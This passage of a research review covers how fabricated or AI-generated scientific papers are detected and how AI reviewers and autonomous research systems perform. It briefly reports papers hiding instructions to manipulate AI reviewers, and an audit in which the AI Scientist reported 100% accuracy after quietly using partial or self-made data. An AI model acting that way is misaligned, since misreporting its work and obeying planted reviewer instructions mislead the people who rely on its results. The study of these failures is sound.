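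In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts says limits like this are already common in Europe. The main German and Dutch research funders judge applicants on a few attached publications, and every hiring committee Huiberts has sat on asked for three, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for had such a limit. Huiberts argues that under such a rule, an applicant gains nothing from a fourth paper and does better to improve the other three. The argument is sensible, but Huiberts has no figures on whether researchers under these rules publish less.

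Reading three papers closely also takes longer than counting thirty. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 made their own suggestions for review and hiring, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says many of the changes may temporarily increase faculty workloads. Fortnow once asked job candidates to upload one paper and isn't sure that someone always read it.

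Such a limit would reduce the demand for long publication lists, including any that people buy. It would do much less to deter buyers who need only one paper and work where nobody will ask them to explain it in person.

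## Controlled tests of detectors for text, images, tables and references

Publishers rarely reveal how often their screening tools are wrong, but outsiders can test similar tools on papers whose origin they know. They collect genuine papers, add fakes they have made themselves or found among retractions, and count how many of each a detector flags. This gives much more reliable estimates of error rates than a journal can get from its own submissions. But the estimates apply only to the kind of fake tested, and by the time a study appears, forgers usually have newer AI models than the one that made the study's fakes.

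### How a text detector works

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and picks one, usually one of the most likely. Many detectors run a language model over a finished text to calculate how probable each token was, given the ones before it. They often summarise the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the text has a perplexity of 20. AI-generated text tends to have lower perplexity than human text because it contains fewer surprising words, but a formulaic methods section written by a person can also have low perplexity.

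DetectGPT, a 2023 method, gets around part of this problem by changing some of the words and measuring the probability again. A model's own text tends to sit near a local peak of its probabilities, a property called curvature, so almost any change makes the text less likely. Human text usually doesn't, so a change can push the probability either way. Another method, Binoculars, compares the scores that two models give the same text. In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) shuffle the sentences instead. They found that AI-generated texts vary less in perplexity than human texts before shuffling, and more afterwards.

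Other detectors are trained classifiers, like the one for cancer papers. They learn from examples of human and AI text and use whatever features distinguish the two.

A common measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold for flagging a text varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

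Both kinds of detector do worse on text from unfamiliar models. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (Mao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that DetectGPT scored 0.92 when the model that computed the probabilities had also written the text, but only 0.6 on text from another model. OpenAI's classifier, trained on GPT-2 output, failed on text from ChatGPT. Even a classifier trained on text from 27 models in ten subject areas did poorly when both the model and the subject were new.

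### Tests on scientific writing

Human raters did poorly in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*. They judged five kinds of text, from purely human to purely AI-generated, and got 19% right. They recognised 5 of the 30 human texts, called 12 a mixture and attributed 13 to AI. They recognised 3 of the 30 texts that an AI had written from scratch.

The false-positive rate for those human texts is 43% if "mixture" counts as a correct answer and 83% if it counts as a mistake. Software also gives in-between verdicts, and studies count them differently, so their false-positive rates may not be directly comparable. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, which tests three popular detectors on abstracts, counts a human abstract as a false positive whenever a tool doesn't classify it as human.

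Detection software can do very well on unedited text. Wang, Jairath and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished writing boosts the risk of human-authored manuscripts being miscredited as AI-generated*, tested detectors on research letters from a dermatology journal. The detectors classified 97% to 100% of the originals as human. After ChatGPT had polished the letters, the detectors flagged 75% to 85% as AI-generated, 15% to 25% of them with high confidence. These flags are arguably correct if the aim is to identify where the text came from, since ChatGPT did choose many of the words.

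The study also compared American authors with authors from China, Korea and Japan. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, object that an American address doesn't reliably indicate an author's first language, because many researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere. Earlier work had found that detectors flag non-native authors more often, but groups of authors also differ in their topics and purposes for writing, which could affect the results.

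*Style as a Confound* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing 135,389 documents from an editing service before and after a professional improved the English, so the author and topic stay the same. Some of the 13 detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others gave it a higher one, and heavier editing produced bigger shifts. The shift was large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of the 13. Whether awkward English puts an author at a disadvantage therefore depends on which detector the journal uses.

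### A limit on any text detector

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found that several kinds of detectors lose accuracy when someone rewords the AI's text. They also proved a limit on how well any possible detector can perform.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. If 50% of human passages and 30% of AI passages contain a semicolon, the gap for the set of passages with a semicolon is 0.2. TV is the largest such gap for any set of passages. It is 0 if people and the AI write every passage equally often, and 1 if they never write the same passage.

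At a given threshold, a detector flags some set of passages. By the definition of TV, the share of AI text in that set can exceed the share of human text by at most TV. So sensitivity can be no higher than the false-positive rate plus TV, and of course no higher than 1. Averaging this ceiling over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts could catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that false-positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

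The theorem is undisputed, but it severely limits detectors only if TV is small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve, and they found that larger versions of GPT-2 did come closer to human web text. To measure this, however, they had to reduce the vocabulary to five groups of tokens, which discards most of the differences a detector could use. The assumption may also fit chatbots poorly, because companies train them to answer in a certain style rather than to imitate the average writer. The sudden popularity of "delves" suggests that a capable model can still have recognisable habits.

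Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit becomes much less restrictive when the detector has more text from the same source. Suppose some feature appears in 60% of an AI's passages and 40% of a person's, and nothing else distinguishes them, so TV is 0.2. Judging by one passage, a detector would be right 60% of the time. With 25 independent passages, it could check whether most have the feature and be right about 85% of the time, rising to about 98% with 101 passages. In general, the number of passages needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so if TV halves, the detector needs about four times as much text. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), takes the same view and calls the original conclusion pessimistic.

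The reply explains why researchers can measure AI use across thousands of abstracts but can't reliably detect it in one. It is less useful to an editor judging a single manuscript. The passages in a manuscript share a topic and an author, so each new one adds less information than an independent passage would. The argument also assumes that all the text comes from one source, which is a more serious problem because many manuscripts now mix an author's sentences with a chatbot's.

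### Generated images

Software that searches for reused images reduces each picture to a set of numbers and looks for similar sets elsewhere in the paper or in a database. A generated blot has no original to find, so a checker would have to notice something wrong in the picture itself or ask for the raw file from the microscope or scanner.

Multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, might notice such faults. In *THEMIS*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on 4,054 questions about scientific figures, including micrographs and medical scans. For 152 questions, they used real cases from 41 retracted papers. For the rest, they altered figures from published papers by joining parts of different pictures, copying objects within a picture, duplicating panels or changing the text so that it no longer matched the figure. They also used image generators to redraw parts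 of pictures and make whole new ones.

GPT-5 came first with 56% on an index that combines all the tasks and penalises uneven performance. Most of its separate scores were lower:

| Task for GPT-5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Recognise an object copied within a picture | 73% |
| Recognise text that contradicts the figure | 61% |
| Recognise an AI-generated picture or part of one | 44% |
| Recognise parts joined from different pictures | 44% |
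| Identify how someone altered a duplicated panel | 33% |

It was even worse at marking where the forgery was. On AI-generated images, scores ranged from 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 67% for InternVL3.5-8B, a much smaller model. InternVL may label images "AI-generated" more readily than the others, since it recognised only 31% of the joined pictures. An editor would need to know how often each model flags a genuine picture as fake, which these scores don't measure.

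The real cases were about as hard as the artificial ones. Among the real cases, GPT-5 correctly identified 44% of the joined pictures and copied objects. But these cases mostly involve older kinds of fraud, so they hardly test whether a model can find a published generated image.

All 16 models and the image generators date from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably do better on the same questions, but they would also face better forgeries. In a sample of 100 of GPT-5's mistakes, 43 involved failing to use expert knowledge and 37 involved misperceiving the picture. Better models may well fix both problems, but a generated micrograph without mistakes would still go undetected.

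### Tables with no experiment behind them

Machine learning papers report most of their evidence in tables of scores, and a chatbot can fill in such a table without running an experiment. Huang, Peng and Qu studied whether the invented numbers look different from measured ones in *TAB-AUDIT* (2026). They took 1,012 recent papers on language processing and had GPT-4o write 976 more on similar topics, with made-up results. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 of the tables did only somewhat better than chance (AUROC 0.66).

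The method's central idea is that a model can easily copy the layout and labels of a results table but has more trouble inventing believable numbers to go with them. Imagine a table in which two well-known systems score 71.6 and 76.3 and the authors' own system scores 98.6. The labels are completely ordinary, but the last number is odd. To measure this, Huang and colleagues make two versions of each table, one with the numbers masked and one with only the digits. A small language model computes the perplexity of each version, and *d* is the perplexity of the digits minus that of the labels. The mismatch score compresses this difference so that extreme values don't dominate:

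mismatch = sign(*d*) × log(1 + |*d*|)

As expected, invented tables had higher mismatch scores on average. But the mismatch alone is a weak test, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the small model.

Genuine and invented tables also differ in simpler features of their numbers. About half of the genuine tables have a row in which one number is the difference between two others, as when authors report an improvement over a rival system, compared with 24% of GPT-4o's tables. Invented numbers repeat more often, and invented columns are more likely to rise or fall steadily from top to bottom.

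The most informative features described the table's shape, such as its number of rows and columns. These features alone, without the numbers in the table, reached an AUROC of 0.963. But shape can't show whether anyone ran an experiment. It probably reflects how GPT-4o tends to lay out a table when asked for a paper.

This would explain the results when Huang and colleagues tried their detectors on 197 papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2. They had set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of genuine papers.

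| Features | AUROC, GPT-4o | Caught, GPT-4o | AUROC, GPT-5.2 | Caught, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features combined | 0.987 | 93.3% | 0.883 | 21.8% |
| Perplexities and mismatch, from GPT-2 | 0.884 | 37.4% | 0.855 | 17.3% |
| Perplexities and mismatch, from Qwen | 0.902 | 35.4% | 0.808 | 3.0% |

An AUROC of 0.883 is still high, but it averages over thresholds that no editor would accept. At the strict threshold, the best detector missed almost four in five of the new fakes. The version that used the Qwen model flagged 3.0% of the invented papers and 5.5% of the genuine ones, which is worse than flagging papers at random.

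The thresholds are also unreliable, because Huang and colleagues set them using only 51 genuine papers, so a 5% false-positive rate means two or three papers. In some of their additional tests, the actual rate was as high as 17%. The detector also takes the median over all the tables in a paper, so one invented table among several real ones may not affect the result. Merged cells and complicated page layouts can cause further errors.

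Huang and colleagues also ran the combined detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, a leading language-processing conference, and it flagged 17. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of genuine papers, and it flagged only 1.2% of these, so all 17 could easily be false alarms. Huang and colleagues rightly treat them as papers to check, without accusing anyone.

The benchmark also lacks papers in which an AI system wrote up an experiment it had really run. All of its AI-written papers have invented results. A detector that responds to the way AI formats tables would flag both kinds of paper. A high mismatch score shows only that a table is unusual, whereas the GRIM test can prove that a mean is impossible.

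### Looking up the references

Checking whether a cited work exists doesn't require a theory of how AI writes. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, built a program that splits each entry in a reference list into its title, authors, year and venue. It then searches for the title in an index of computer science papers, then in Google Scholar, and finally on the open web. If it finds nothing, a language model reads the entry again in case the program split it wrongly, and the search starts over. The program flags the reference if the closest title is less than 90% similar, a difference of more than a word or two in a long title.

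Xu and colleagues ran the program on 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million references. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the flags by hand. They found that 1,301 of the flagged references were real papers and 490 were websites, code repositories and the like. The remaining 739 were invalid: 603 that nobody could trace and 136 real works with seriously wrong details. The program wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand valid references, but because invalid references are so rare, seven in ten of its flags were wrong.

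Some of the untraceable references look machine-made. A 2025 paper cites an article on watermarks by "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering", but no index contains it. However, before ChatGPT was available, a 2022 paper cited a non-existent article from a 2021 conference. People also copy references from one another, and 16 of the papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. It seems fair to attribute much of the rise to AI, but not the whole 1.61%.

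To see what the program missed, Xu and colleagues checked 400 references that had passed, and all were valid. But the sample is far too small to rule out many more invalid references than the 739 they found. If 0.75% of the passed references were invalid, or about 16,500 of 2.2 million, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 400.

Other counts from 2026 show the same rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with non-existent references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in a computing-education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. These numbers are small, and the 17 came from only seven publications.

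Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They measured how many titles had no match before chatbots became common and attributed any later increase to AI, without trying to identify individual invented references. For 2025, they estimated 146,932 invented references in three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. In August 2025, the rate was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences. Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references, so authors had probably accepted some of a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up.

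Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025, twice as many as the biomedical audit described earlier found in more than three years. The audit checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, which a computer can look up directly, so it would have missed invented references that had neither. Zhao and colleagues included references without such numbers, but the increase they measured may also include real works missing from the databases. The true number is probably between the two, which is a very wide range.

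Existing safeguards miss many of these references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had non-existent references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, yet Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references still got through. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing. This fits a survey by Xu and colleagues, in which about three quarters of reviewers admitted they don't check references thoroughly.

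Journals could check references automatically, but the available tools vary a lot. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) checked all 104 references from three documents by hand, then tried five of these tools on them.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
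| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the tool with the fewest false alarms wrongly flagged 28% of the real references, compared with less than 0.1% for Xu and colleagues' program. However, the test used only three documents, and some of these tools also compare authors, journals and dates, where harmless discrepancies are common. Many errors came from misreading the PDF, and a journal could avoid most of those by asking authors for a structured list of references.

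The check still takes little work compared with almost any other, because a computer can do the search and a person only has to look at what it flags. ACL has already used such a check on its 2026 papers, and Badalova and Mayr report that it found non-existent works in the reference lists of more than 100 accepted papers.

A check that references exist is also easy to pass. Invented references arise when a model writes them from memory. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for references in various fields, and between 14% and 95% of the results were invalid. Access to a search engine made no consistent difference in their test, so it may not be enough to prevent this. But a tool that has to retrieve every entry before citing it would pass, and programmers can build one from the same public databases that the checkers use. The cited paper may still not support the author's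 claim, and someone has to read it to find out.

### From the test set to the journal

Text detectors have performed poorly in use. According to *Reimagining pharmacology education*, OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months because it caught only 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, first claimed a false-positive rate of 1% and later admitted it could be up to four times as high in some cases. Those products are old, but *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a similar gap today between the accuracy that vendors report and the errors that independent studies find.

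The gap exists partly because authors switch to new models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examines running several detectors in response and flagging an abstract if any of them does. It sets each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. The false alarms add up, as they do with a journal's other screening tools, and ten such detectors could together flag nearly 10% of human abstracts. A journal that retires a detector whenever it adds a new one would keep the rate at 1%, but it would miss text from authors who still use an older model.

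The other reason is that fraud is much rarer in a journal than in a test set, where half the papers are usually fake. Suppose 2% of the papers a conference receives have invented results. About 26% of the combined table detector's flags would be right if GPT-4o wrote all of those papers, but only about 8% if GPT-5.2 did.

AI-written text, by contrast, is now common, so a good detector will often be right when it flags text as AI-written. But this is little help in finding fraud. Suppose 25% of submissions contain AI-written text, 2% are fraudulent, and all the fraudulent ones contain AI-written text. Even a perfect text detector would flag 25 of every 100 papers, and 23 of those would not be fraudulent.

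## Machine-made papers judged by human and AI reviewers

Some AI systems now choose a research question, run the experiments and write the paper themselves. Their developers disclose this, so no one has to detect it. To judge the quality of the research, the developers have mostly sent the papers to reviewers, as human authors do, and increasingly those reviewers are also AI systems.

### From an idea to a manuscript

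Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed the best-known of these systems, the AI Scientist, with university researchers in Britain and Canada. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes how it works. The system covers only machine learning, where a computer can run the whole experiment.

Given a broad theme, a language model proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops ideas that are too close to existing work. It then writes code for the experiments. An early version had to adapt code that people had written, but the newer one writes code from scratch.

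The newer version tries many variants of an experiment in parallel and arranges them as a tree. Each node holds a script and its results. If the script crashes, or a model that can read images finds a fault in the plots, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to fix it in a new node. If everything works, it may try to improve the experiment. The system first gets a basic version working, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and finally removes components one at a time to see which matter (an ablation study). After each stage, a language model picks the most promising node as the starting point for the next.

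Another model then fills in a conference template using the results and notes, and the system searches for papers to cite. A run takes several hours, sometimes more than 15. The numbers should come from code that ran, unlike those in a results table that a chatbot made up. But the code may not do what the paper describes. Choosing the best-looking result at every stage also favours lucky results, although the system can repeat an experiment with different random numbers to see how much the outcome varies.

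### Three papers at a workshop

In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, the team sent three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop on negative results at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones.

One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short of it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the top-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, having decided in advance to withdraw all three. The team's own researchers also reviewed the papers and thought one was good enough for a workshop but none was good enough for the main conference.

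This is a modest result. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three ordinary submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. People had also picked out the most promising outputs at each stage and checked that the code ran and implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. But somebody would still have had to find those three, and finding the good papers takes the most effort once machines write papers in bulk.

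### The same accuracy with opposite errors

The team built the Automated Reviewer to score papers in bulk. A language model writes five reviews of a paper, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. It then acts as a senior reviewer and combines the reviews into a decision. The team compared these decisions with ICLR's actual decisions on the same submissions. The human benchmark was a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees.

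| | Human committee, compared with a second committee | Automated Reviewer, compared with ICLR 2025 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% |

The Automated Reviewer matches people on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, but it makes the opposite mistakes. Human committees reject many papers that another committee would accept, while the Automated Reviewer accepts half of the papers that people rejected. If 10% of a batch of machine-made papers deserved acceptance, about 15% of the papers the Automated Reviewer accepted would deserve it, compared with 24% of those a human committee accepted.

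Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer has a higher F1 score than human reviewers, 0.67 to 0.49. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. But it rises when a sample contains more accepted papers, and the samples differ. Random decisions score 0.48 in the ICLR 2025 sample, so the human figure isn't a fair benchmark there.

The team used the Automated Reviewer to show that the AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and more computing time. This is probably right, since a reviewer that is equally lenient to every version can still rank them. But the reviewer may not distinguish better research from better writing.

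### 166 papers in 17 days

In February 2026 a company called Analemma began running a system named FARS in public. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that it produced 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, at a cost of about $186,000. That is $1,120 per paper, not much more than the $788 that paper mills typically ask for a first authorship. FARS began with nine suggested topics and was free to choose others. AI safety and alignment was the most common topic outside the nine, with 13 papers.

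The AI Scientist's team had chosen which papers to submit, but Analemma released everything, including the failures, and then recruited volunteers to review the papers. The reviewing took about three weeks, longer than the research. In that time, 55 people wrote 282 valid reviews covering 140 papers, and the other 26 papers got none.

The scale ran from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average rating was 3.17. About 18% of the reviews gave a 6, and none gave more. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer, and the other two were among 95 papers with two or three reviews. Reviewers rated the presentation higher than the soundness or the contribution, and 93% of the reviews criticised the experiments, mostly for testing too little. The reviewers, who had access to the code and logs, also reported integrity problems in 39 papers.

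These ratings aren't directly comparable with a conference's, because the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, chose which ones to review, and were told not to penalise short papers.

Tang and colleagues also ran the papers through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer anyone can use online. It gave them an average of 5.00, while the human average per paper was 3.23. Yet it rated only 1.8% of the papers at 6 or above, compared with 11.4% for the human reviewers. It scored weak papers too high and, if anything, scored the best ones lower than people did. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since the volunteers couldn't give a 5. But *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which tested three models on 300 ICLR submissions, also found that the models used a narrower range of scores than people did. Their ratings didn't separate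 the papers ICLR chose for talks from those it accepted as posters. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the field, AI reviewers seem to favour AI-written papers largely because they are lenient towards weak work in general.

This makes it hard to interpret the scores of newer systems. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) presents a Google system that improved on the best published result in 86 of 107 research problems. Its papers averaged 5.7 from the Stanford reviewer, higher than accepted papers at two top conferences. But the system revises each paper in response to simulated peer review, which may tailor the papers to what AI reviewers score highly. The improvements on published results are better evidence, because they don't depend on a reviewer's taste.

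Human judges were much harsher in a smaller trial by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, which the Chinese news site ifeng covered in August 2026. The researchers gave leading AI agents six days and about $3,000 of model use to investigate the topics of two unpublished conference papers. Experts rated the results 2 and 1 out of 6, finding the experiments strange and the conclusions too general for the evidence. Two papers are a small sample, but the contrast with ScientistTwo makes sense, because an agent that has to beat a known score can tell when it has succeeded. These agents had to decide for themselves what would count as good evidence, and they stopped with more than half of their budget unspent.

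### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), written by the organisers, reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every paper from 1 to 6, using the same instructions. The average rating was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.23 from Gemini. A human expert who had not seen the AI reviews then reviewed each of the 79 papers with the highest combined scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

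On those 79 papers, where scores could differ by at most 5 points, GPT-5's scores differed from the human expert's by an average of 0.91, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had reported only the results that suited them. Some overrating is expected, because papers that the AI reviewers overrated were more likely to be among the 79. No human expert reviewed the other 174, so the conference's results can't show how many good papers the AI reviewers turned down.

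The AI reviewers did find real mistakes, such as a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A separate program flagged 142 of the 253 papers for having at least one reference it couldn't find, though such programs also flag many real references. The organisers also caught two papers containing instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers. Authors said that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage for 23% of the submissions, but for only 15% of the accepted papers. This suggests that human help still improved the papers.

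### What AI reviewers notice

Agreement with human scores is a poor way to judge an AI reviewer, since two reviewers can give the same score for different reasons. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual criticisms instead. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%.

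This is impressive, but the comparison favours the AI reviewers somewhat. They could make at most five criticisms, while the human reviews contained nearly nine on average, including minor ones. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer. They often misunderstood the conventions of a specialised field or lost track of material in long supplements. All 82 papers had ended up in good journals, so the study doesn't show how well AI reviewers handle bad papers.

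Two AI reviewers raised the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a panel of AI reviewers is much less useful than one would expect from its size. The Automated Reviewer's five reviews all come from one model, so they probably overlap even more.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured what AI reviewers miss. They planted 357 errors, ranging from a typo to a conclusion that contradicts the abstract, in recent astrophysics and machine learning papers and tested 12 AI reviewers on them.

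| Errors found | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, the team's own system | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 41% | not tested |
| Two small models trained on human reviews | 2% or less | 3% or less |

The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%, so a journal that says only that it uses "AI review" tells readers very little about how many errors it will catch. Most systems raised false alarms less than 10% of the time.

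Misrepresented sources were the hardest errors to find in astrophysics. Skepthical retrieves the cited papers and compares them with the author's claims. It caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%.

A planted error usually conflicts with something else in the paper or in a source it cites, so a reviewer that scores well on this test may still miss invented results that are consistent with each other. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) got AI reviewers to accept unsound papers written to persuade. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that conferences should test AI reviewers properly before handing reviewing over to them. That seems right for acceptance decisions, but the case for using AI to find errors that a person then confirms is already fairly strong.

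### Borrowed ideas

A reviewer who checks only for mistakes can also miss a plagiarised idea. Experts in an earlier study had rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, suspected that those experts had not looked hard enough for the original sources. They asked 13 specialists in language processing to assume that 50 AI-written documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals, four examples from the earlier study and ten papers by the AI Scientist.

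The specialists rated each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Counting another six cases, which remained open because the authors couldn't be reached, would bring the total to 36%. Three of the confirmed cases were papers by the AI Scientist, whose literature search is supposed to prevent such overlap.

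One proposal from the earlier study describes a "resonance graph" where the original paper has a "weighted adjacency matrix". The substitution resembles a tortured phrase, but it reads like a new concept, and none of the earlier reviewers noticed it.

Plagiarism software did far worse than the specialists. Turnitin didn't identify the source of any confirmed case. To test software on more examples, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals. Turnitin and OpenScholar, an academic search system, detected none of the 36 they were tested on. Language models detected about 89% when given the original alongside the copy, but only 51% to 69% when they had to search for the original themselves. So the main difficulty is finding the original. The test included no original proposals, so it couldn't measure how often a detector would flag one by mistake.

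The 24% figure has its own weaknesses. People who expect plagiarism will find more of it, and researchers may be quick to see their own ideas in someone else's work, though they did reject some of the accusations. A bigger problem is that the specialists judged no human-written proposals, so nobody knows how many of those would have looked borrowed under the same suspicion. The models also date from 2024, and newer systems can search the literature more thoroughly. But when Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*, they found a reported method for checking novelty for only 38% of them.

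### What acceptance proves

Acceptance by human reviewers means that a few people who know the field read the paper and found nothing seriously wrong, usually without rerunning anything. Reviewers also disagree with one another. When two committees reviewed the same papers in NeurIPS experiments in 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

This randomness helps anyone who submits in bulk. If a weak paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a system that writes and submits 166 of them would get about eight accepted, and its developer could present those eight as proof of quality. An acceptance therefore means little unless the developer states how many papers the system wrote and submitted, and how people chose among them.

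Defenders of these systems reply that human papers face the same test. Lu and colleagues call blind peer review perhaps the "ultimate and fairest test" of the AI Scientist's work. Anyone who dismisses an accepted machine-made paper because nobody reran the experiment would have to dismiss most human papers too. Defenders could add that an autonomous system can save every script and log, which could make its work easier to check than a human laboratory's.

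Critics answer that the test has always depended on signs of effort as well as the text, such as a thorough ablation study or a well-organised discussion of earlier work. These used to take so long to produce that an author who provided them had usually done the research as well. Suppose that 90% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones once showed such care. Seeing it would have tripled the odds that a paper was sound. Machines now produce the same signs with little time or effort from the author, and if every paper has them, reviewers can no longer use them to tell sound papers from unsound ones. Tang and colleagues told their reviewers not to extend the usual assumption of good faith to AI-generated papers.

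The FARS reviews only partly support the critics. Presentation was the papers' strongest point, as the critics would expect, but the overall ratings correlated more strongly with the reviewers' ratings of the contribution (0.74) than of the presentation (0.45). So good writing didn't help these papers very much. However, the reviewers knew the papers were machine-made and could look at the code. The specialists in the borrowing study, too, found the copied ideas only after someone had told them to be suspicious. A conference could test how much this knowledge matters by sending the same machine-made papers to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group where the papers came from.

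Human authors now use the same tools to write and polish their papers. The defenders may therefore be right that human and machine-made papers face the same test, but that test has become weaker for human papers too.

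## Audits that compare AI-written papers with their code and logs

Someone who reads only the paper has to trust its account of the experiments. But an AI system that does research on a computer also writes the code, and it usually leaves result files and logs. An auditor can compare these with the paper and sometimes rerun the experiments. Since 2025 several teams have tried this, mostly using AI models as auditors.

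### Four faults that a finished paper can hide

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for four faults in two research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. A system might choose easy datasets, let test data leak into training, report whichever measure of success looks best, or try many methods on the test data and report only the winner (post-hoc selection).

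The team invented a task so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", determines its correct label. To test for leakage, the team secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels. Even a method that learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%.

Neither system accessed the test answers. But the AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs. In those runs it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers did not always mention this.

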